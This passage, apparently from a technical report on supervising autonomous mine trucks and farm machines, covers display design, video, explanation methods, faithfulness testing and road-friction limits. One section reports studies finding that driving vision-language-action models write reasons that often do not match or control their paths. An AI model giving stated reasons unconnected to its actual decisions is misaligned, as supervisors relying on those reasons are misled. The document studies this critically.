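The scale of the map affects how much warning a driver gets. If a truck and a light vehicle approach each other, both at 40 km/h, the gap between them closes at about 22 metres per second. On a map that shows only the next 100 metres, the truck appears less than five seconds before they meet. A map that shows 400 metres gives the driver about 18 seconds. The gap shrinks by about 44 metres during a two-second look at the screen, and the vehicles also need distance to brake.

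Drivers shouldn't have to change the scale themselves at such a moment, as the driver at the intersection in January 2015 did. The display could zoom out automatically to include any permission line that will soon cross the vehicle's route. Zooming out makes nearby vehicles look smaller, so at busy intersections an arrow at the edge of the screen pointing towards an approaching truck might work better.

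The screen should be close to the driver's normal line of sight, without blocking the view of the road. A driver can't watch the traffic while looking at a map on a display between the front seats. In control rooms, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues saw monitors so high that controllers had to tilt their heads back, and systems that needed excessive use of a mouse or similar device. Better explanations could add to the mouse use if a controller has to click on each stopped truck to find out why it has stopped.

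### What supervisors of farm machines ask to see

*Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Mann, Edet and colleagues) reports a survey that asked farmers what they would want to know about a self-driving crop sprayer. At least 75% of respondents recommended showing the items in this table.

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Machine | Engine temperature and speed, fuel, oil pressure, leaking hoses, whether the boom is folded, agitator |
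| Spraying | Boom height, nozzle status, area covered, spray pressure, application rate, travel speed, wind |
| Navigation | Current location, route taken, overhead view |
| Warnings | Plugged nozzle, breakdown, obstacle, loss of satellite positioning, unexpected shutdown |

Most of these items concern the machine's condition and the quality of its work. The planned route appears only among the respondents' own suggestions, and between 51% and 75% thought a warning about a change of route would be useful. The questionnaire may not have offered the planned route as an option, so this doesn't show that farmers are uninterested in a machine's plans. But the difference from mining makes sense. A sprayer usually works alone in a field along predictable rows, so a blocked nozzle is more likely than a collision at an intersection.

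Mann and colleagues also list seven things a remote supervisor should be able to do, including seeing the machine's position in the field, receiving notice of anomalies, asking about planned actions, and stopping the machine or changing its plan. Of the seven, asking about planned actions comes closest to a requirement for explanation.

The information the screen must show also depends on where the supervisor is. Farmers might watch the machine from another tractor in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office or off the farm. One analysis favoured the edge of the field for large grain farms, since the farmer can bring supplies, make repairs and reach a stopped machine quickly. A farmer there can also check many things by looking at the machine, whereas someone in an office depends on the interface for everything.

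### Video

Most of the farmers surveyed, and most of the designers the researchers consulted separately, wanted live video of the sprayer. Experiments have had mixed results on how much the video helps.

*The importance of real-time visual information for the remote supervision* (Panfilov and Mann, 2018) describes a simulation of an autonomous farm machine in which more than 75% of participants reported that live video helped them understand the machine. But according to Mann and colleagues, participants spent only 30% of their time looking at the video and didn't typically use it to detect malfunctions. The video mostly gave them a sense of security, while they relied mainly on the gauges and indicators.

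Nunoo's later experiment found a clearer benefit. Twenty people with no farming experience watched for sprayer faults using two versions of a screen. Both had indicators and a forward view, and one added video of the left and right booms. Participants identified 94% of faults correctly with the added video and 79% without it. Response times were similar, at roughly three seconds. The statistical test treated the 320 responses as independent even though they came from 20 people, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

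The two results may be compatible. Nunoo's side cameras were level with the spray nozzles, so participants could see some of the faults directly. This suggests that video helps most when it shows the part that might fail. General footage of a machine driving across a field is reassuring but adds little to what the indicators already show.

Several studies can help designers decide where to point the cameras. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed a sprayer operator who looked at nine areas and spent 39% of the time on the area ahead. Mann and colleagues describe a study in which 29 experienced operators rated ten video clips and generally preferred views of the boom and nozzles, the field ahead, and the sprayer from above. Five of the clips contained little that the operators considered relevant, so showing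 all ten views would have wasted half the screen space.

People don't always prefer what helps them most. In an experiment on steering with the help of a camera, participants preferred a camera tilted 20 degrees below horizontal because it let them see further ahead, but they steered most accurately with a tilt of 30 degrees. In a later test for remote supervision, participants preferred 30 degrees and rated it easiest for detecting and interpreting objects on the ground.

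Sharper video can also take longer to arrive. Nunoo cites measurements in which the delay rose markedly with resolution. A few seconds of delay may be acceptable for checking a nozzle, but not for checking whether someone has just walked behind a truck.

Video doesn't have to be on all the time. Mann and colleagues describe an orchard system in which the tractor stops when it detects an obstacle, and the interface displays a warning. The supervisor then reviews the video and either clears the tractor to continue or sends a worker to remove the obstacle. In another tractor system, the screen showed which part of the image the software had classified as an obstacle. A supervisor can check this simple explanation of the machine's reasoning at a glance. If the marked area contains only tall grass, the stop was a false alarm.

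### Sound and motion

A dozer operator in the cab can hear the engine labour and feel the machine tilt, and designers have tried to reproduce these sensations for remote operators. The most relevant evidence comes from Dudley's 2014 trials at the University of Queensland, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues summarise. Dudley compared combinations of visual, auditory and motion cues for driving a dozer remotely, with bulk pushing at surface coal mines as the intended use. Visual quality affected performance most, and motion cues added no further benefit.

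*Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, a paper on remotely driven road vehicles, also reports that image quality significantly affected how well operators performed. A mine choosing between a moving seat and better cameras should probably buy the cameras.

The information drivers get from motion can still be useful, despite Dudley's result. That result concerns people driving a dozer, and a controller with 25 trucks couldn't feel all of them through one seat. A wheel slip matters to the controller because it means the road is slippery. A message such as "Three trucks have slipped on the north ramp in ten minutes" would convey this better than vibration and also reveal a pattern that no single driver could feel.

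Sound has the advantage of reaching people who are looking elsewhere. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest using it to identify the mode of a remotely operated drill, so the operator doesn't have to keep checking the screen. A horn can warn people on foot before a truck moves, although in the boarding incident one operator was already about to board when the horn sounded and had to step out of the way. Sound can also go unheard in a noisy workplace. One operator at the Queensland gold mine reported being unable to hear the proximity alert with the volume low and hearing protection on.

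Vibration may help in noisy conditions. Mann and colleagues describe a test of seven kinds of warning, in which participants played a game while supervising a simulated sprayer. Participants responded fastest to a visual warning combined with vibration, though the difference was statistically significant only with tractor noise in the background.

### Is more information always better?

There is some evidence that transparency helps. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that people's performance consistently improved across its simulations as the machines became more transparent. Participants also considered transparent machines more trustworthy, which is good only if the machines deserved the trust. The 2014 account of the model states that transparency should reduce people's trust in an unreliable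 machine.

More information is not always better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that workload should rise with the amount of information, because people have to read and process whatever a designer adds. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, analysed 14 empirical articles and describe the literature's results as mixed. They see a shift from displays that are always highly transparent towards ones that adapt to the person and the situation. In Nunoo's experiment, a quarter of participants felt that the added video reduced their understanding of the machine, even though accuracy improved overall.

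The proximity display at the Queensland gold mine shows how additional information can be nearly useless. It listed the codes of detected vehicles, six to a page, without their direction or distance. The detection range was reportedly many hundreds of metres on the surface but could be less than 20 metres underground, where the system sometimes missed vehicles. A new code could therefore mean a vehicle was around the next corner or far away. Drivers would have been better off with fewer vehicles on the screen and an arrow beside each one showing its direction.

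A common compromise is to show a few essentials and let people ask for the rest. Kong and colleagues describe this as a core interface with explanations on demand, and 75% of Nunoo's participants wanted video on demand. This works when people know they're missing something but fails when they are confident and wrong. The staff who thought two trucks had lost their radio link had no reason to click a button labelled "Why has it stopped?", because they believed they already knew.

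The interface should always show a stopped truck's mode, what is holding it and what would release it, at least to anyone responsible for sending people towards it. Engine data, sensor images and the reasons for its route can usually wait until someone asks. Displays that adapt automatically should also keep the truck's status visible. If the software hides it because the controller seems busy, the controller may send a technician to the truck without seeing that it could still move.

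## How a vehicle's software produces an explanation

Several programs help turn sensor readings into a message such as "stopped for an object, may move by itself". On a driverless truck, perception software detects objects, planning software chooses a path, traffic control decides which truck may use which stretch of road, and the screen software puts the outcome into words. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) found that much of the research on explainable AI deals with a single neural network, and that only a handful of studies deal with a whole vehicle and its interacting parts. Winikoff (2024) describes a similar gap for other systems with several components. When a truck stops for an object, even a perfect account of the object detector would not explain why the truck didn't drive round it.

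### From the log to the screen

Suppose a loaded truck, number 12, is climbing the north ramp at 14 km/h when its lidar reports an object in the lane. The truck's software can plan a path round an obstacle if the other lane is free. This invented log covers the next four seconds.

| Time | Program | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07.1 | Perception | Object 881, type unknown, 0.6 m high, 38 m ahead, in lane. Lidar yes, radar no |
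| 10:42:07.2 | Planning | Carry on: rejected, object in lane is over 0.3 m high |
| 10:42:07.2 | Planning | Pass: rejected, truck 7 has the other lane |
| 10:42:07.2 | Planning | Stop: selected |
| 10:42:07.3 | Mode | Autonomous to exception, reason code OBJECT_IN_LANE |
| 10:42:11.2 | Motion | Speed 0, object 30 m ahead |

A real log would also hold many routine entries, such as wheel speeds and radio checks, so the software has to pick out the few that matter. The rule about objects over 0.3 metres triggered the stop, and the reason code is a short label that a programmer attached to that rule in advance. Codes are fast and consistent, but each one covers many situations. This code would be the same for a rock, a cloud of dust or a person, and it leaves out the second rejected plan.

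A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another, while a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The same log can support several explanations of each kind, depending on the question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did it stop rather than carry on? | The lidar reported an object in its lane. Without that report, it would have carried on |
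| Why did it stop rather than pass? | Truck 7 had the other lane. If that lane had been free, it would have passed |
| What would let it move now? | Ten seconds with no object detected, or a free lane to pass in |

The last answer comes from the rules for restarting, not from the log, and those rules may differ from the rules for stopping. In this example the truck restarts by itself, but another design might wait for a controller to release it. Software that reversed the stopping rule would give the wrong answer for that design, and a mechanic walking up the ramp would be relying on that answer.

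The screen could then show "Truck 12 stopped on north ramp. Object in lane, truck 7 in other lane. May move by itself when either clears." This message rightly leaves out most of the log. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of the social sciences which concluded that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, and usually give only some of the causes.

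### Tracing the rules

When hand-written rules produce a decision, the software can record which rules it ran and what each one returned. Some software uses a state machine, which is a list of states and the events that switch between them. In that case, the software can record each state and the event that caused each change. The record would show, for example, that truck 12 switched from autonomous to exception mode because of a detected object.

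Many robots use a behaviour tree instead. The tree runs its branches in a fixed order, and each branch reports success, failure or "still running". Truck 12 might have a tree with three branches, tried from left to right: carry on, pass, stop. The first branch begins by checking whether the lane is clear. The check fails, so the tree tries the second branch, which checks whether the other lane is free. That check fails too, so the truck stops.

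A trace like this is easy to produce and accurate, but the simplest ways of reading it give poor answers. Some earlier methods answer "Why are you doing this?" by naming a branch higher up the tree. For truck 12, the answer might be "because I am handling an obstacle", which is true but nearly useless. These methods also can't explain why something didn't happen.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, developed a method that can. It works in three steps:

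1. While the robot runs, the software saves every change in the robot's situation and the result of every node in the tree.
2. It builds a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. Part of this comes from the tree itself, and part from knowledge about the environment that an engineer supplies.
3. Given a question of the form "Why A and not B?", it restores the recorded situation, changes one earlier variable at a time and recalculates. It keeps the changes that produce B. If no single change does, it tries pairs, then larger groups up to a limit.

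A supervisor might ask why truck 12 stopped instead of passing the object. The software searches for a change to the situation that would have made the truck pass. Removing the object makes the truck carry on without passing anything, so the search discards that change. The truck does pass when the other lane is free, so the search returns truck 7's use of that lane as the reason.

Love and colleagues tested whether the method could find a known cause. They ran a simulated robot, altered one variable at the start, and ran it again. If the robot behaved differently, they asked the method about the first difference and checked whether its answers included the altered variable. With randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 altered runs differed, and the method found the altered variable in all 687. It also did so in all 196 differing runs of a larger simulation, in which a robot led a person through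 a memory exercise. The answers took about half a second on average.

A 100% score was easier to reach because the search used a model that matched the simulation's rules, and a long list of answers got full marks if the planted cause was anywhere on it. In the memory exercise, the method returned almost 10 explanations on average and as many as 37. For truck 12, it would also return "because the check for a free lane failed", which is correct but adds nothing. A controller needs one or two answers, so the software also needs a way to choose among the explanations. Love and colleagues suggest filters such as whether anyone could act on the cause.

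The method also depends on the same situation always producing the same decision, which is doubtful with noisy sensors. And it can't find a cause that is missing from its model. If no engineer has recorded that spray from a water cart can cause false lidar detections, the search will stop at "the lidar reported an object".

### Comparing the costs of plans

Some planners score their options instead of rejecting them one by one. Each plan's score is the sum of several penalties, and the truck follows the plan with the lowest score. The software produces an explanation by subtracting one plan's penalties from another's.

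In another invented example, truck 12 has a planner of this kind and stops even though the other lane is free.

| Penalty | Stop | Pass | Pass minus stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 40 | 5 | −35 |
| Closeness to the ramp's edge | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| Total | 40 | 65 | +25 |

Passing the object would have saved the truck time, but the penalty for driving near the edge outweighed the saving. The contrastive answer is "It didn't pass because that would have taken it too close to the edge." The counterfactual is that the truck would have passed if the edge penalty had been below 35, for example because a smaller object left more room.

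This method needs the list of plans, the penalties and their weights. It fails when the alternative in the question was never on the list. If the planner didn't generate a path round the left of the object, there is no total penalty to compare, and the explanation should say that the truck didn't consider going that way. The method can also mislead when the results are close. If stopping had a total penalty of 64 and passing had 65, confidently attributing the decision to the ramp's edge would hide that a tiny change in the sensor data could have reversed it.

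A controller's screen should show a reason such as "too close to the edge", not points such as "edge penalty 60". A controller can check the reason on a camera, but the points mean nothing to someone who doesn't know how an engineer chose the weights.

### Dispatch decisions

Controllers also want to know why the dispatch software sent a truck to one place and not another. Some dispatch rules are easy to explain. *Challenges of Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Dispatching* (2020) describes a rule that sends each truck to the destination with the fewest trucks waiting or on their way. If truck 12 goes to the stockpile, the explanation is the truck count for each destination, such as "three trucks at the crusher, one at the stockpile".

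An optimiser is harder to explain because it plans for many trucks together, and the best overall plan may look wrong for one of them. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, propose a method for this kind of problem. Applied to haulage, it would work roughly like this:

1. The controller asks why truck 12 didn't go to the crusher. The software turns this into a new constraint, "truck 12 goes to the crusher".
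2. It adds the constraint to the original problem and looks for a plan at least as good as the one it chose. If no such plan exists, the controller's alternative is worse.
3. It finds a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together. Removing any one of them would end the conflict.
4. It links these constraints in a graph and attaches a plain-language template to each.
5. A language model turns the graph into a short answer.

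The answer might be "The crusher takes one truck at a time, and trucks 7 and 9 will arrive first. Waiting behind them would mean one fewer load this shift." Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on project scheduling and on planning university degrees, not on trucks. The language model gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors when it had the graph, and explaining a plan usually took less time than computing it. But there can be several minimal sets of conflicting constraints, so a controller may see only one of several valid answers. In a busy pit, the dispatch software may also replace the plan before anyone reads the explanation.

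Learned dispatch strategies can be even more opaque. In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) modelled an open-pit mine in which software assigns trucks to shovels and dumps to move as much material as possible in a shift. One of their techniques generates many strategies at random, then repeatedly simulates them and discards the worse half until one is left. The computer stores each strategy as a single number. To choose a truck's destination, it scrambles that number together with the current state of the mine, and the result determines where the truck goes.

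With such a strategy, there is no good explanation for a single decision, such as sending truck 12 to shovel 3. The strategy did well overall in simulation, but no part of it compared shovel 3 with shovel 4. The other technique produces a large table of choices. Budde and colleagues consider both forms hardly useful to mine operators, so they convert the strategies into decision trees, which a person can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. A controller can see from the tree when the strategy chooses shovel 3, but not why that is a good choice.

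Decision trees often serve as surrogate models, simpler models that imitate a complicated one. A tree is trained on a large set of situations and the original model's decisions in them, and it produces readable rules that mostly agree with those decisions. A tree that matches 98% of a truck's past decisions may still be wrong about an unusual stop on the north ramp, because its overall score hardly reflects the rare cases that controllers are most likely to ask about.

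People also need a way to ask for an explanation. In *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024), users of a passenger transport planner choose from a list of questions, such as "Why wasn't the passenger assigned to the vehicle on the upper left?" A similar list would suit a control room because the controller wouldn't have to type and the software couldn't misinterpret the question.

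### Explaining a learned detector

The rules explain why truck 12 stopped after its detector reported an object, but not why the detector reported it. If the detector is a neural network, there may be no readable rule to trace.

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over an image or a set of lidar points. For truck 12, the map might highlight a patch of points in the lane 38 metres ahead. If it highlighted the edge of the sensor's cover instead, an engineer would suspect dirt there.

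A controller might see the same scores as a chart: lidar points in lane 0.61, object height 0.24, radar −0.12, speed 0.03. The chart probably wouldn't change what the controller does, since it doesn't show whether the object is a rock or dust. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* warns that some methods produce explanations too technical for most of the people involved. *Interpretability requirements*, from the university's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, recommends explaining individual decisions to end users. The chart does describe an individual decision, but in terms that only a developer can use.

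The screen would be more helpful if it stated one fact from the chart in words: "Detected by lidar, not by radar." That combination makes dust a more likely cause, although radar can also miss a rock. Shown next to a camera picture with the detected area outlined, like the one in the tractor system described earlier, the message could let a controller judge the stop in seconds.

Attribution can also mislead engineers. Some methods produce much the same output even after the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work from 2018 showing that such methods explain nothing about the model. According to *Vision* (2026), a paper on making AI systems interpretable, attribution identifies only candidate causes, and a further test is needed to show whether they matter. For truck 12, an engineer could delete the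 highlighted lidar points and run the detector again. If it still reported an object, the map would have highlighted the wrong points. The edit has to be realistic, though, because a hole in the lidar data might itself change the detector's output.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. "Stopped for a rock" is plausible on a ramp where rocks often fall from trucks, even if the truck actually stopped for dust. Asking controllers whether they like an explanation therefore can't show that it is faithful.

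The basic test of whether an explanation is faithful is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also checks the new explanation, which should mention the change if the decision changed and leave it out if it didn't. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a failure in a language task. Adding the word "grayish" switched a model from near certainty in one answer to 94% confidence in another, but its explanation didn't mention the word.

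An engineer could test truck 12's explanation by replaying the stop in a simulator:

1. Replay the recorded data unchanged. The truck should stop again, or the simulator isn't reproducing the event.
2. Delete object 881. The truck should carry on.
3. Put the object back and delete something irrelevant, such as a sign beside the ramp. The truck should still stop.
4. Put the sign back and free the other lane. The truck should pass.

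The explanation "stopped for an object in the lane" may still be faithful even if the truck stops after the engineer deletes the object. A grader's safety bubble may also have overlapped the lane, and either cause would have been enough to stop the truck. The engineer would then have to remove both to see any effect, which is why Love and colleagues' search tries pairs of changes when single changes fail. An explanation that names only the object is still dangerously incomplete in this case, because clearing the object won't release the truck.

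It makes sense to run this test on a library of recorded stops before a mine starts using the software, since nobody can run it while a queue forms on the ramp. It also makes sense to repeat the test after each update, because a change to the planner can leave an old reason code attached to a rule that now does something else.

### Language models and mission logs

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat interface that let operators question underwater vehicles, which they can't see, in ordinary language. An expert watched videos of missions and explained each of the vehicle's actions aloud, and the researchers turned these explanations into a decision tree. When an operator typed a "why" question, the software checked the tree against the mission's status and history, then filled in a sentence template with the likely reasons and a confidence level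 for each.

When an operator asked why the vehicle was spiralling up, for example, the interface gave two possible reasons: getting a satellite position fix or moving to a safe depth. When the operator asked again later, the interface gave only the first. It could also explain that the vehicle wasn't getting a fix because the rules didn't allow one on that part of the trip. The approach works with any control software because it doesn't need access to the software's internals. But the tree contains an expert's beliefs about the software, and if they are wrong or out of date, the explanations will be too.

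Language models have removed much of the work of writing templates and anticipating questions. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a language-model assistant for finding errors in ROS, a widely used set of software for robots, and cites work that trained models to explain navigation failures from logs. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested nine models on 1,230 questions about three robot systems. The models could accurately answer questions about the software's structure, but some repeatedly misunderstood how its parts communicated. This would be a problem at a mine, where several of the worst misunderstandings have been about which machine had lost its link and what would happen when the link came back.

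Love and colleagues compared their search with two language models on the memory exercise. They gave the models the full log and descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal model. The smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, found the planted cause in 6% or 20% of runs, depending on the prompt, while the larger, with 32 billion, found it in 45% or 53%. In 188 of 190 runs with the simpler prompt, the smaller model cited variables that didn't exist.

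The comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models. The simpler prompt asked for one reason, while the search could return dozens, and both models are small and now dated. The strongest current models would probably do much better. Love and colleagues also accept that splitting the work between several model calls might help. But a controller still has to check the log to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one, and the explanation was meant to make that check unnecessary.

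It is safer to let other software find the reasons and use the language model only for the wording, as Lera-Leri and colleagues do. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tried something similar in a laboratory copy of a factory task, in which a robot and a person inspect cases for computer drives. The software compares plans for the task by cost, duration and number of steps, then applies formal rules to determine which plan is better in which respect and which plans are unusual. The language model only rewrites the resulting facts. Its versions were shorter and scored better on a readability formula, and a measure of similarity in meaning suggested that they had kept the content.

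That similarity score may not be strict enough for a mine, because it could rate "The truck may move" and "The truck may not move" as close when they share nearly all their words. Templates may also be good enough for common events. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. For a stopped truck, the best choice is probably a fixed sentence with the object, the place and the release condition filled in. A language model could be more useful for interpreting unusual questions, such as "Has anything else stopped near there today?"

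Engineers can use language models with less risk, because they have time to check the answers. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes giving a model a robot's sensor data, task and actions, and asking why the robot failed. The researchers compared the answers with experts' notes on failures in kitchen tasks, such as a robot dropping a pot it was carrying. They then used the method to sort failures into categories. Engineers who applied it to a month of stops on the north ramp might find that most happened in dust just after a loaded truck had passed.

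### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some newer driving models produce an explanation as part of driving. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the pedestrian", and then outputs a path. The evidence so far, which comes from models for road vehicles, suggests that showing this sentence to a supervisor would often be a mistake.

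Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) applied the faithfulness test to four such models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the scene the same and rewrote the model's stated reason, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", then measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. For scale, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras. The table shows the results for the three models they tested on the same set of driving events.

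| Model | Stated decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

Changing the stated decision had at most about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. For the fourth model, ORION, it had no more effect than rewording.

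AutoVLA usually drove to the side named in its text, so the text described its path fairly well. But changing the text's content affected the path less than deleting the text did, so the content doesn't seem to have influenced the path much. A supervisor could use such text to predict a turn, but not to learn why the vehicle made it.

The Alpamayo models' paths ended on the stated side about half the time, which is no better than guessing. This test may slightly underestimate how often the models did what they stated, because it was based on which side the path ended on, and a vehicle that nudges left on a road bending right could still end up on the right.

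Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object the model had named as its reason. The new text never described the removed object as still there, but the new path didn't always match the text. In one scene, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but the path stayed about the same.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) compared driving models trained with and without various inputs. It also found that removing the written reasoning made little difference to planning, whereas removing information about the vehicle's own motion and route made planning much worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that models given contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, produced nearly identical paths as long as they had their cameras or their record of recent motion. In its tests, the text had no measurable influence on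 Alpamayo-1.5, the model that responded most to changed content in Manalu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different edits and measures, so the disagreement may be about whether a small effect counts.

One likely cause is the design of the models. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some models produce the text and the path separately from the same visual information. The text can then describe the scene sensibly without influencing the decision.

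If a haul truck used a model like this, its messages to supervisors should come from the parts of the system that demonstrably control the truck, such as the planned path, the brakes and the stopping rules. The screen should also show detection and braking separately, because "Person detected" doesn't mean the truck will stop. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes between a model having information about a hazard and that information controlling its path.

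## Displays that show the limits of the system

Besides explanations of what a truck did, controllers also need to see when the road, the sensors or the data are becoming too poor for it to work safely, preferably while there is still time to slow it down. Even a faithful explanation of why a truck stopped doesn't show how close it came to being unable to stop.

Engineers can set some of these limits in advance, such as the maximum speed on a ramp or the maximum age of a position report. The software compares a measurement with the limit, and the display can then state whether the truck is within it. The software can only estimate other quantities. No instrument on a truck directly measures the grip of the road 50 metres ahead, so the display should show a range, such as "grip between 0.25 and 0.4".

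A truck can also encounter conditions that its software can't recognise. If nobody designed the detector to deal with smoke, it may miss a vehicle inside the smoke while every indicator stays green, because the indicators show only whether the truck has passed the checks its designers thought of.

Even a known limit can go out of date. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines put considerable effort into testing software updates before installing them, partly because manufacturers provide limited information about what has changed. If an update alters how a truck brakes or filters out dust, the limits shown on the controller's screen may still be those of the old software.

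### The same truck on a dry and a wet ramp

Road grip is the easiest limit to work through with numbers. The friction coefficient, μ, is the greatest grip force the tyres can produce divided by the force pressing them onto the road. When a truck brakes on a downhill ramp, friction slows it by up to gμ cos θ, where g is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and θ is the angle of the ramp. Gravity pulls it down the ramp by g sin θ. The stopping distance from speed v is therefore:

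d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

The truck that slid in July 2017 was travelling at 47 km/h down a 7-degree ramp. There is no published friction measurement for that ramp, so the friction coefficients used here are illustrative. The truck would stop in about 23 metres with a coefficient of 0.5, but would need about 113 metres with a coefficient of 0.2.

The distance grows almost fivefold because, wet or dry, the truck needs a friction coefficient of about 0.12 on this slope just to avoid speeding up. That leaves roughly 0.38 for slowing down on the dry road but only 0.08 on the wet one. If the coefficient falls below 0.12, the truck can't stop on the ramp.

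On a map, both trucks have the same speed, lane and permission line. If their sensors detect obstacles 60 metres away, the truck on the dry road can stop with 37 metres to spare, but the truck on the wet road would need another 53 metres.

The formula gives the shortest possible stopping distance because it assumes that the truck brakes instantly, in a straight line, and uses all the available grip. Each second of delay adds 13 metres at this speed, and steering round a bend uses some of the grip. The truck's mass cancels out of the formula, but a loaded truck's brakes may be too weak or too hot to use all the available grip.

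The timings from 2017 suggest that 0.2 is a plausible value for μ. According to the incident summary, the truck took four seconds to stop after braking hard at 9 km/h. The formula then gives a μ of about 0.19, although the roadside bank helped stop the truck. The estimate is rough because the truck was sliding sideways on a curve.

A controller doesn't need to see μ. A more useful message would be "North ramp wet. Trucks detect objects at 60 m but need 113 m to stop. Speed reduced to 30 km/h." At 30 km/h, a truck could stop within 60 metres even if it began braking a second late. The software should slow the trucks without waiting for approval, and the controller should be able to see why from the message.

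### Finding out how slippery the road is

People at mines have usually judged how slippery a road is by experience and "gut feel", according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Mine road safety* (2011). The regulator commissioned a pilot study of a more objective test, which uses an ordinary light vehicle with anti-lock brakes. The driver brakes hard from about 35 km/h, and a portable accelerometer records how quickly the vehicle slows.

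*Safe Road System* (Tulloch and Stocker, 2013) describes thousands of these tests on 108 road surfaces at 18 Queensland mines and divides the results into four bands. The last column here applies the braking formula to the edges of each band, for a truck travelling at 47 km/h down the 7-degree ramp.

| Friction on level ground | Guidance for haul trucks | Stopping distance on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
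| Above 0.45 | Safe operation | Under 27 m |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | Caution | 27 to 39 m |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | Potentially hazardous | 39 to 69 m |
| Below 0.25 | Hazardous | Over 69 m |

In the lower three bands, a supervisor decides what restrictions to impose. The bands are a reasonable starting point for a display, but a light vehicle's tyres and brakes differ from a haul truck's, and the bands were not designed for driverless trucks. A mine would also need stricter speed limits on steep ramps than on level roads with the same friction. Jarrot, who works for a company that sells a friction-testing app, gives the same bands in *Measuring friction on haul roads* and reports that friction testing is less common at mines than one might expect.

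A friction reading can go out of date within minutes. Safe to Work's *Situational awareness in changing conditions* describes a manned coal truck that lost traction at low speed about half an hour after rain began, then slid 50 metres down a ramp. A water cart can make a road slippery even faster. Tulloch and Stocker found that friction had dropped to an unsafe level at one tight curve because the cart slowed there while spraying at a constant rate.

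A grip reading should expire after a set time, or sooner if something changes the road surface. If a water cart passes at 14:10, the display should replace "Grip 0.48" with "Grip unknown since watering at 14:10", and trucks should slow down until someone tests the ramp again. The software already has the water cart's position, so it could do this automatically.

Trucks can also estimate grip as they drive, but the most accurate method works only when the tyres are already slipping. Cameras can classify the surface further ahead, but only roughly. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (Svensson and Törngren, 2021) found in simulations that neither method was satisfactory alone, but that combining them produced nearly optimal driving. In a fleet, one truck's slip can warn the next truck early. An empty truck could also brake briefly on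 a clear stretch to test the surface before loaded trucks use it.

A warning about grip should lead to a specific action. For adverse weather, the Western Australian code from the Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests stopping work, changing the route or reducing speed, but leaves mines to decide when. After the Jimblebar collision, Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* pointed out that the code had no specific guidance on heavy rain. "Adverse weather" is also hard to program, whereas software can check a condition such as "friction below 0.25, or no test since rain began".

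### Dust, position, maps and data

There are few published thresholds for the other limits. The figures in this table are illustrative, and a mine would have to set its own based on the truck's speed, size and stopping distance.

| Limit | Signal | Illustrative threshold | Display | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust or rain on sensors | Distance at which the sensors detect a known marker post | Less than the stopping distance plus 20 m | "Detects objects at 35 m, needs 50 m" | Truck slows, and stops if the range keeps falling; crew cleans the sensors |
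| Position error | Estimated error, and disagreement between satellite position and radar or lidar | 1 m, where the truck has 2 m to spare on each side | Circle round the truck showing where it could be | Truck stops; controller keeps vehicles out of the next lane |
| Outdated map | Difference between scanned ground and the map | 0.5 m in height, or any excavator move since the last survey | Hatched area, "changed since 13:40" | Controller closes the area until the builder updates it |
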